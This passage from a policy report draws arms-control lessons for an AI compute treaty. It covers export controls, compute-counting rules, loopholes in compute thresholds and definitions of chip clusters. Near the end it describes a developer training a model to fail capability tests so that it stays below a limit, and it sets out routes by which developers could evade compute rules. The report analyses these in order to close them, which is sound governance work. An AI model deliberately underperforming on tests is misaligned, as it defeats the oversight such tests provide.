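The suppliers made a larger change in 1992, when they agreed to sell goods on the trigger list to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover all its current and future nuclear activities. Countries outside the treaty therefore lost the advantage of lighter inspection. But the new condition would not have stopped Iraq, which already had full-scope safeguards and hid its weapons work from the inspectors. In 1994 the group added a principle that a supplier must also be satisfied that a sale won't contribute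 to proliferation, whatever treaties the buyer has signed.

The full-scope rule exempted contracts that a supplier had made before accepting it. China joined the group in 2004 and later built two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, claiming that a 2003 agreement covered them. The United States disputed this. The members could have limited the exception to listed contracts for named reactors.

In 2004, soon after the Khan network was exposed, the group adopted a catch-all control, under which governments should be able to stop the export of an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. A catch-all closes the biggest gap in any list, because a buyer cannot avoid it by choosing a slightly weaker alloy or a less accurate machine. In 2003 German officials warned a small company, Optronic, not to export aluminium tubes without a licence, because they suspected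 the tubes were meant for North Korean centrifuges. The company shipped 22 tonnes anyway, the authorities had the cargo stopped in Egypt, and a German court jailed the company's head.

That case depended on intelligence. Where the government knows nothing, a catch-all relies on the exporter to recognise a suspicious order and report it, and even an honest exporter may not recognise one. As with a ban on assistance, the rule should cover exporters who have good reason to suspect, as well as those who know. It should also let the government require a licence by notifying the company.

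### The exemption for India

The 1992 rule barred most nuclear trade with India because India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh to seek an exemption. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes three days of bargaining among the 45 suppliers in Vienna in September 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end the trade if India held another nuclear test, and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. India demanded a "clean" exemption, without such conditions. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, but gave way after India's foreign minister repeated the country's existing pledge not to test.

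The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows members to sell India listed goods for civil plants under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to separate those plants from its military ones, to adopt the group's export rules and not to spread enrichment technology.

In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) called the decision a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". Supporters could also point out that three decades of isolation had not disarmed India, and that the deal would put more of its reactors under inspection.

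Opponents objected that India would get the benefits of the treaty without giving up its weapons. Imported fuel would also free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, even if inspectors accounted for every gram of the imports. The Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business for the NSG* warned that India could produce bomb material faster as a result. Pacific Forum's *NSG Waiver for India* reports fears that other countries would seek similar exemptions.

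Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only on the supplies themselves, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India kept those safeguards. The article therefore does not support the charge by WILPF, a women's peace organisation, that the exemption violated the treaty's rules. But in 1995 the treaty's parties had jointly declared that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards. The group's 45 governments set that declaration aside for India, and most of the treaty's parties had no vote on the decision.

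The exemption was poorly drafted, even if the bargain was sound. The text is "based on" India's commitments but does not specify what happens if India breaks one. New Zealand declared that a nuclear test would make the exemption "null and void", but the text provides only for a meeting, where any member could block a collective cut-off because the group decides by consensus. An exemption of this kind should lapse automatically if the buyer takes any action on a short list, and the suppliers should need consensus to restore it.

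### Treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

Countries that supply nuclear materials and technology made most of their export rules outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, both include restrictions on trade with non-parties.

| Goods | Trade with non-parties | Since |
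|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin | Transfers banned | 1997 |
| Schedule 2 chemicals, such as an ingredient of mustard gas | Allowed with an end-use certificate for three years, then banned in both directions | 1997; ban from 2000 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate | 1997 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals | Imports banned first, then exports | 1990 and 1993 |
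| Listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators | Imports banned | 1993 |

The chemical convention's delay gave governments time to join and companies time to find other customers. It also gave industry a reason to lobby for ratification. American chemical manufacturers told the Senate that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the country ratified four days before the convention took effect. The parties were supposed to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 after five years, but they never agreed on a ban.

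Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on manufacturers. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs, but it could no longer sell them to the parties, nor, later, refrigerators containing them. South Korea, a large exporter of such goods, joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Countries also joined because of a fund that, from 1991, paid developing countries to switch to other chemicals. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to create it.

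Losing trade matters less to a government that wants a weapon for its security. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of an American attack, after it had used sarin.

The Montreal Protocol also treats non-parties that comply with its limits better than the chemical convention does. Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets parties trade with a non-party if they determine that it meets the protocol's limits and has submitted data to prove it. The chemical convention has no such clause. Taiwan, which cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, could no longer get Schedule 2 chemicals from parties even though it had offered to comply.

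### Promises about end use and re-export

An end-use certificate records a buyer's promise about the goods. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the government of the non-party must certify that the buyer will use it only for permitted purposes and won't transfer it again. The government must also give the chemical's type and quantity, and each end user's name and address. The nuclear suppliers also require the buyer's government to get the seller's consent before passing on the most sensitive items, such as enrichment equipment. Any later recipient must give the same assurances as the first.

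Few exporting governments publish much about how they check buyers' promises of peaceful use, so the public record consists largely of failures that someone discovered. One of these shows that a right to inspect is of little use if the seller doesn't exercise it. In 1959, Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, with a right to inspect it. Norwegian officials inspected it once, in 1961, before the reactor was running. When Norway asked to inspect it again in the 1980s, Israel refused, and Norway had nothing left to withhold in response. In 1990, Israel agreed to return about half of the heavy water.

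A requirement to get the seller's consent before re-export fails when the buyer ignores it and the seller can't trace the goods. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons in war zones, reported in 2017 that Islamic State fighters had captured or otherwise obtained arms that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought in eastern Europe. Both governments had promised the sellers not to pass the arms on, but had supplied them to Syrian rebels. One anti-tank weapon reached Islamic State within two months of leaving the factory.

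Article 11 of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty deals with this kind of diversion. An exporting party must assess the risk beforehand, and may ask for more documents or refuse the sale. A party that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include warning the other states affected. But the treaty does not define diversion, require consent to re-export, or restrict sales to non-parties as such, and Article 11 does not cover ammunition or parts, only complete weapons. The treaty could have required serial numbers, a right to visit the goods after delivery, and an end to deliveries if the buyer refuses a visit. The last requirement would give the buyer a reason to cooperate for as long as it needs spare parts or new orders.

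### A suppliers' club or a treaty duty

A treaty's drafters can leave supply conditions to a group of exporters or require every party to apply them. Schmidt (2005), in *Closing the Gaps*, argues that export controls can extend a treaty's standards to countries outside it, because a seller can demand that a buyer meet those standards before granting a licence. Both arrangements can do this, but they differ in who sets the standards and which sellers must apply them.

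A group of supplier countries can act quickly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's seven original members began meeting within a year of India's nuclear test, and no country had to ratify their guidelines. But any member can block a decision, and World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* notes that the group took seven years to agree on stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology.

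Secrecy lets members share intelligence about suspicious buyers that they would not disclose at a conference of 190 states, but it also makes the group hard for outsiders to trust. The group says that few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have ever been refused listed goods, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Countries outside the group can't check this, because members tell each other about refusals in confidence. The group's 48 governments also can't bind a new supplier that doesn't want to join, as Khan's sales from Pakistan showed.

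For AI, a suppliers' club would be easy to assemble, since a handful of countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But China would probably see a club that excluded it as a continuation of American export controls. An agreement that included both China and the United States should put the main duty in the treaty itself, by barring parties from supplying restricted computing equipment to an outside country unless that country accepts inspection of all its large data centres. If inspectors saw only the imported chips, the country could use those for ordinary work and its domestic chips for a forbidden training run, much as imported fuel frees India's own uranium for weapons.

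A smaller committee of suppliers could keep the list of equipment up to date, but only the full membership should be able to exempt a buyer. Taiwan probably could not join the agreement, so a simple ban on trade with non-parties would cut the parties off from their main supplier of advanced chips. The agreement would therefore need an exception like Article 4, paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol, which allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies with the treaty's controls.

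## Set numerical limits and count training compute

A treaty that restricts large training runs needs a numerical limit and a rule for working out whether a developer has exceeded it. Naval and nuclear negotiators had to write such rules too, and governments repeatedly built what the rules left out.

### Ships, launchers and warheads

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's aircraft carriers, and Japan's limit was 81,000 tons. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count toward the limit. Japan therefore planned the *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons and began building her in November 1929. Five months later, the London Naval Treaty extended the definition to any warship built specifically to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement", so the *Ryujo* counted before she was finished. Putting two hangars on a hull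 kept small to avoid the old definition had made her top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild her soon after she entered service in 1933.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. Satellites could count these launchers but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and the agreement did not limit warheads. During the talks, each side had proposed banning multiple warheads, but on terms the other would not accept. The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could each hit a different target. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, which eventually carried up to ten. Both countries added thousands of warheads without adding launchers. Henry Kissinger, the US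 national security adviser during the talks, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but nobody could check the load of every aircraft every day, so the negotiators attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry sixteen bombs. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with those missiles counted as ten, although it could carry up to twenty. The Soviet equivalent counted as eight and could carry sixteen. The negotiators deliberately discounted bombers because they, and the Americans in particular, worried most about a surprise attack, and bombers are poorly suited to one because they take hours to arrive.

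The unit a treaty limits must be easy to count and must track what the parties fear. Launchers were easy to count, but their number was a poor measure of how many targets an attack could destroy. START's count of attributed warheads understated each side's total firepower but tracked the danger of a surprise attack fairly well.

### Measuring a training run

What governments fear from an AI model is what it can do. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so training compute is a usable proxy, and developers can estimate it before they start. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer must then meet extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose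 AI models* (2025) give a formula for the calculation:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach. An inspector can count chips and time a run, but U comes from the developer's own records. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that applies the formula to a new family of models, used the utilisation measured on a small model to estimate the compute of a large one. The estimate may be accurate, but an outsider cannot check it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

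The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. This margin matters little when crossing the threshold creates a duty to notify a regulator, but a treaty that bans larger runs should require the top of the estimate's range to be below the limit. The parties could also agree in advance how to treat small mistakes. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons in 1974, they knew that nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations.

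The drafters must also say which operations count. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a low-precision operation takes less time and energy. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the higher of the raw count and the equivalent at a standard precision, so a developer can't lower the total by changing the precision. But chips can also do some of the work in integer arithmetic, which a count of floating-point operations leaves out. A treaty should therefore cover "integer or floating-point operations", as California's SB 53 does.

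### Four ways around a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques a developer could use to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. It covers the EU's threshold and a since-revoked US executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

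Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, because it usually takes less than 1 per cent and tens of thousands of people do it. To set the threshold, they looked for the smallest addition that would reliably improve a model's general performance. Using a published formula relating compute to performance, they calculated that 14.4 per cent more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2 per cent, which is just enough to distinguish from chance. They rounded this up to 15 per cent.

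More recent models suggest that 15 per cent is too high. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which it made from an earlier model, V3, mainly by reinforcement learning. In this method a model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. DeepSeek later reported that the work on R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for V3. R1 scored 80 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition for school students, compared with 39 per cent for V3. Chip-hours are not the same as FLOP, and mathematics is only one ability, but a 15 per cent rule would probably not have covered any of this improvement.

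Reinforcement learning can also use much more compute. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the first training run. A treaty should therefore count all training after the first run. To spare hobbyists, it could ignore additions below a fixed amount of compute, rather than below a percentage, as long as it adds up each person's additions to a model.

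The second technique is model reuse, in which a trained system (the teacher) speeds up the training of a new one (the student), as in distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either regulating every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or making the threshold ten times lower for students, so that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would become 10<sup>25</sup>.

The factor of ten is a rough average of very different results. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5, while another model reportedly needed 50 times less. Some of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples also compare the sizes of two models rather than the compute used to train them, and they acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings.

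Two results from 2025 show how much a teacher can help. DeepSeek trained the same mid-sized model in two ways. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47 per cent on the mathematics competition, and learning from R1's answers brought it to 73 per cent. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained a similar model on just 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, using 16 H100 chips for 26 minutes, and its score on the same competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, that training took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or a ten-millionth of a 10<sup>26</sup> limit. No plausible compute threshold would cover training this small on its own. The result doesn't show that anyone can copy a frontier model in half an hour, though, because the competition has only 30 questions and the base model already had much of the knowledge it needed.

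In model expansion, a developer starts training a large model from the weights of a smaller one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 per cent of training compute, and suggest lowering a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or even 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for expanded models. The 76 per cent figure comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39 and 60 per cent on two language models. All three models were far smaller than today's, so the saving at the frontier is largely guesswork. The compute counted for an expanded model should at least include the compute used to train the smaller one.

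The last technique uses more compute when the model runs, for example by having it write a hundred answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They propose converting heavy run-time use into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total.

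This correction is the hardest to apply because the exchange rate differs between tasks. Even their own example mistakenly treats a rise from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per request as a thousandfold increase, when it is ten thousandfold. They also point out that developers may be put off because running a model this way makes every request expensive. But an actor who wants one very good answer, such as a working cyberattack, might pay for it.

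In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that the problem has since grown, because developers now get much of a model's ability from long reasoning and from software that lets it use tools. He finds that none of the EU Act, the American order and Britain's approach covers run-time compute. A limit on training can't cover later use, because the developer cannot know how heavily someone will use the weights in five years. But it can cover the compute used to run models during training. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers and grading them. *Thomson* reports and counts 32 extra chips that only ran a grading model during each such stage.

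### Which rules add up successive runs

The EU Act, two American state laws and the draft treaty differ on whether to add together the training compute used by different developers, and on how to treat a student model.

| Rule | Threshold | Later training by the same developer | Later training by someone else | Compute used to train a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Added | The modifier normally becomes responsible only if it adds more than a third of the original compute | Left out |
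| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Added | The new developer's additions count with the original run | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a compute cost above $100 million | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not added, but the act covers a student of a covered model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million |
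| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training | Each run counts separately | Each run counts separately | Not mentioned |

The EU guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of developing the same model, even after release. The developer must count the compute used to generate training data with another model, including data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the internet. A developer could exploit this exception by using a great deal of compute to generate training data and then publishing it. A treaty should count the compute that a developer or its affiliates use to generate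 training data, whether or not they publish the data.

The one-third rule for outsiders leaves a larger gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the total is 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above the EU line. But the first company stopped below the line, and the second added only 28 per cent, less than a third. Five companies that each added 30 per cent in turn would nearly quadruple the total. The rule is only an indication, and the Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says outsiders will become responsible only in exceptional circumstances, which is sensible when the duty is largely paperwork. In a treaty that bans certain models, the same rule would give companies a reason to divide up the work.

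SB 53 counts compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. This covers a company that takes over someone else's model, but it is less clear whether it covers changes a third company made in between, because the wording refers to only one developer. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026, before it took effect, to bring its wording close to SB 53's. The RAISE Act's original clause on distillation is still useful to drafters because it regulated a student model on the basis of its teacher.

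Scher and colleagues describe their limits as applying to "total training FLOP", but the article that sets the limits prohibits "any training run" above the threshold. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP bars large post-training runs on existing models, but the draft has no rule for adding up a series of smaller ones. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need approval, so inspectors could refuse the second or third, but nobody has to report runs below that level. A hundred successive runs just below 10<sup>22</sup> would approach 10<sup>24</sup>, ten times the post-training limit. They estimate that the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored would need about a week for each run, so the series would take about two years. Inspectors could argue that a planned series is really one run, but the draft could remove the doubt by stating that such runs are added together.

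### A worked example

Suppose a treaty limits training compute to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the first training run and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning. The developer complies if the treaty counts each run separately, but exceeds the limit if it adds them together, as the EU and California do, because the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer also exceeds the limit if the treaty counts fine-tuning that uses more than 15 per cent of the first run's compute, because the reinforcement learning uses 22 per cent. If a different company did the reinforcement learning, the EU's one-third rule would leave neither company responsible.

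Suppose this model already existed when the treaty took effect, and another developer wants to match its ability with less compute. The developer has the older model, the teacher, write a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of explanations and solutions. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use, so a teacher that uses 500 billion weights needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to write them. The developer then trains a new model, the student, on this text with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of what it took to train the teacher.

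| How the treaty counts the student | Total | Above the 10<sup>26</sup> limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| Plus the generated data (EU method) | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| That total, multiplied by 2.5 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| That total, multiplied by 10 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| That total, plus the teacher's training | 1.22 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

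The original RAISE Act would also have covered this student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs around $100 million, so the student's compute would cost about $12 million, well above the act's $5 million threshold. A treaty should state such a threshold in FLOP, because the price of computing falls.

Adding the teacher's full compute closes the gap, but it would treat every student of that teacher as a restricted model, even a tiny one that sorts customer complaints. Multiplying the student's own compute by an agreed factor works more like START's bomber rule. The factor will be wrong in individual cases, but inspectors don't have to work out how much each student learned. If it is too low, as START's number was for bombers carrying ordinary bombs, developers will shift towards distillation. Even a factor of ten does not cover the 26-minute training run, so a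 treaty needs a measure other than compute for students trained with very little of it.

A clause on counting might read:

> 1. The training compute of a model is the total number of integer and floating-point operations used to:
>    (a) train its weights, in any number of runs and by any person;
>    (b) train any earlier model whose weights it incorporates; and
>    (c) generate, select or grade data for its training, including data that the developer discards or publishes.
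> 2. If a developer trains a model on data that it knows, or has good reason to suspect, comes largely from a restricted model, the total in paragraph 1 is multiplied by ten.
> 3. A model exceeds the limit if the highest figure within the margin of error exceeds it.

The phrase "by any person" covers every company in the chain, but the last one has to know how much compute the others used. Developers who release weights should therefore have to publish the running total of training compute with them. The knowledge requirement in the second paragraph protects developers who train on ordinary web pages, some of which a restricted model will have written.

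### When training needs less compute

Critics object that any fixed compute limit will soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months, though the halving time could plausibly be as short as five months or as long as fourteen. If the eight-month rate continued, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years.

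In Europe, critics complain that the threshold is too low. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models cross 10<sup>25</sup>. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Some researchers have proposed 10<sup>26</sup>. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had not committed to a change, though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

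Both complaints can be right, because they concern different purposes. The EU wants to single out the most advanced models, so it has to raise its compute threshold as the frontier moves. A treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability from appearing at all would have to lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. If its drafters followed the frontier as the EU does, they would raise the limit even as each FLOP became more useful.

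Scher and colleagues deal with this by setting their limit slightly below the compute of leading models in mid-2025, which leaves some room for progress, and by restricting research that makes training more efficient. Any margin is temporary, and at the Epoch rate a limit set ten times below the level the parties fear would last about 27 months. The parties would need a quick way to lower the limit, and governments whose companies are close to it will resist. Still, the objection is stronger against a permanent number than against compute limits in general, because anyone without the latest methods still needs a large run, and large runs are easier to find than small ones.

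### Capability tests as a second trigger

Testing what a model can do would catch student models trained with little compute, efficient new methods, and small models that become powerful when they run for longer. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that year, combined this idea with a compute threshold. The draft, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations "in 2024". That would have set the threshold at a level of ability, which better training methods could not have changed. But developers would have had to guess how their model compared with others on "commonly used" benchmarks, and the legislature removed the clause. A treaty could be more precise by listing the tests, and the scores at which a model is covered, in an annex.

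The EU Act allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions, based on what a model can do. The Commission can classify a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than those models, but must supply the evidence and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. The developer can't base its argument on a promise to install safeguards.

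A treaty should borrow only the first half. The Commission has authority over the companies it regulates, but a treaty usually creates no such authority over its parties, and each government would be tempted to vouch for its own developers. A good result on a capability test should therefore never exempt a model from the compute limit. The treaty should also avoid the EU's standard of matching "the most advanced models", because that level rises as new models are released, and a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a rival model can do it better.

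Tests still come only after training. Scher and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting inspectors ask for copies of a model during a monitored run and pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying. But the draft allows this only for runs large enough to need monitoring, which leaves out the student models that take the least compute to train. For those, the treaty could require a test before a developer releases or sells any model that has learned from a restricted one.

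A developer that wants a model to stay below the line also has reason to make it do badly on the tests. It can test the model without tools, give it too little time to reason, or train it to fail particular questions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had a similar weakness, because it judged a ballistic missile's range by its owner's tests. Inspectors should therefore run the tests themselves, with a generous budget of run-time compute written into the annex and the right to fine-tune the model first. They would also have to keep the exact questions secret, which may make governments reluctant to accept a ban that depends on them.

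## Cover chips, clusters and rented computing

Outsiders can't see a training run, and a developer that plans to exceed a compute limit won't report the run. But training needs chips, and large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Draft AI agreements therefore control hardware as well as training. If nobody can gather enough unmonitored chips to reach the limit in a reasonable time, inspectors can concentrate on sites with larger numbers of chips.

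An owner can evade hardware rules by splitting a large cluster into small ones, moving chips around, renting them, or buying a product that does the same job but falls outside the rule's description. The last has already happened. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Because a chip had to exceed both limits to be restricted, Nvidia had to change only one feature. By November it was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800 by slowing the links on its H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s that it could lawfully buy. The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test in October 2023.

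The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had the same weakness. Ansari describes how it made cloud companies report clusters that exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and had links faster than 100 Gbit/s. This rule covered only machines in a single data centre, so a company that split such a cluster between two buildings would not have had to report it.

### The covered chip cluster

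Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this problem by making each test sufficient on its own. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are co-located, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Parties must keep every covered cluster in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

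| Element | Evasion it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity than 16 H100s | Buying many slow chips instead of a few fast ones | Groups of 16 or fewer |
| More memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB) | Choosing slow chips with enough memory for a large model | Models small enough to need less memory |
| Physical co-location | Claiming that machines in one building are separate because no cable joins them | How close together the chips must be |
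| Links above 25 Gbit/s in total | Spreading a cluster over several buildings, or replacing one fast cable with many slow ones | Training methods that need little communication |
| "Networked to perform workloads together" | Joining distant sites over ordinary internet connections | How inspectors prove what the machines are doing |

The memory limit matters because chips have to hold a model in memory while they train it. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but 96 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. Fourteen H20s are only about as fast as two H100s, but their combined memory exceeds 1,280 GB, so they form a covered cluster.

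The wording still has two problems. Article V of the draft, which contains the duty to declare clusters, restates the definition in brackets as a set of chips "with capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents" and leaves out memory, so a government could cite the brackets to keep its H20s undeclared. The phrase "any set of AI chips" is too broad. Read literally, it requires no connection between the chips, so a single chip in Paris would belong to a covered set with 16 others in Tokyo. The drafters presumably meant the three tests of a networked cluster to apply to every set, and the text should say so.

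They should also define co-location. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip servers "residing in the same building", which suggests that two such servers next door would not count. But if three unrelated companies each kept one server in a shared office block, the servers would together form a covered cluster. This makes sense for a commercial data centre, where one customer could be behind several accounts. For other buildings, the treaty could let the companies show that they are independent.

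### What sixteen chips can do, and what ten groups can do

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 8-bit precision, so sixteen of them running at half that speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate they take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, above which it bans training. Scher and colleagues conclude that anyone could cross the lower threshold on undeclared chips, but that crossing the upper one would be "somewhat impractical".

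Scher and colleagues set a limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training existing models. They don't say how long one undeclared group of 16 chips would take to reach it, but the time is about 73 days. This is the more worrying case because developers have already released the weights of many strong models, so someone who wanted a better one would be more likely to improve an existing model than to start again. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might have to lower the threshold to eight H100s, which would double the time.

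Ten groups of 16 working together without loss would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under 18 hours, 10<sup>23</sup> in a week and 10<sup>24</sup>, the ban's threshold, in 73 days. Even if they lost half their work because of the distance between them, they would reach the threshold in less than five months.

None of the ten groups exceeds the capacity limit. If they are in different towns and communicate over ordinary internet connections, they don't meet the tests for co-location and link speed either. Only the words "networked to perform workloads together" make them a covered cluster. The draft prohibits the training run in any case, but those words put the owners in breach as soon as they connect the groups without declaring them, so inspectors need not wait until someone has counted 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

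"Networked" may be too narrow, because the owners could argue that it excludes sites that take turns or exchange data by some other means. The treaty could instead cover chips that "contribute to the same training run, however they exchange data".

### Training across distant sites

In a data centre, chips exchange results at nearly every step of training, which requires very fast links. With DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Other methods compress what the sites send. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that developers can probably combine these ways of reducing communication. A limit on link speed that prevents training with today's methods may therefore not prevent it with later ones.

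Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small for any proposed monitoring rule. Published experiments only partly support this. The largest distributed training run Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the threshold for the draft's ban, and matched the quality of a model that Meta released in 2023. The simulation extrapolates its estimates of lost efficiency from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. It also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years.

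Rahman modelled the draft's limit on capacity alone, and recommends adding one on memory. Sites with little memory have to train a smaller model than would be ideal, or share a larger one between them and lose more efficiency. Rahman also favours chip registers, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections, but expects little from caps on internet speed or traffic monitoring, because a developer could get round both. The draft would ban research into training outside monitored facilities, but Google published another version of its method in 2026, and a treaty can't withdraw published research.

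### Splitting, moving and selling chips
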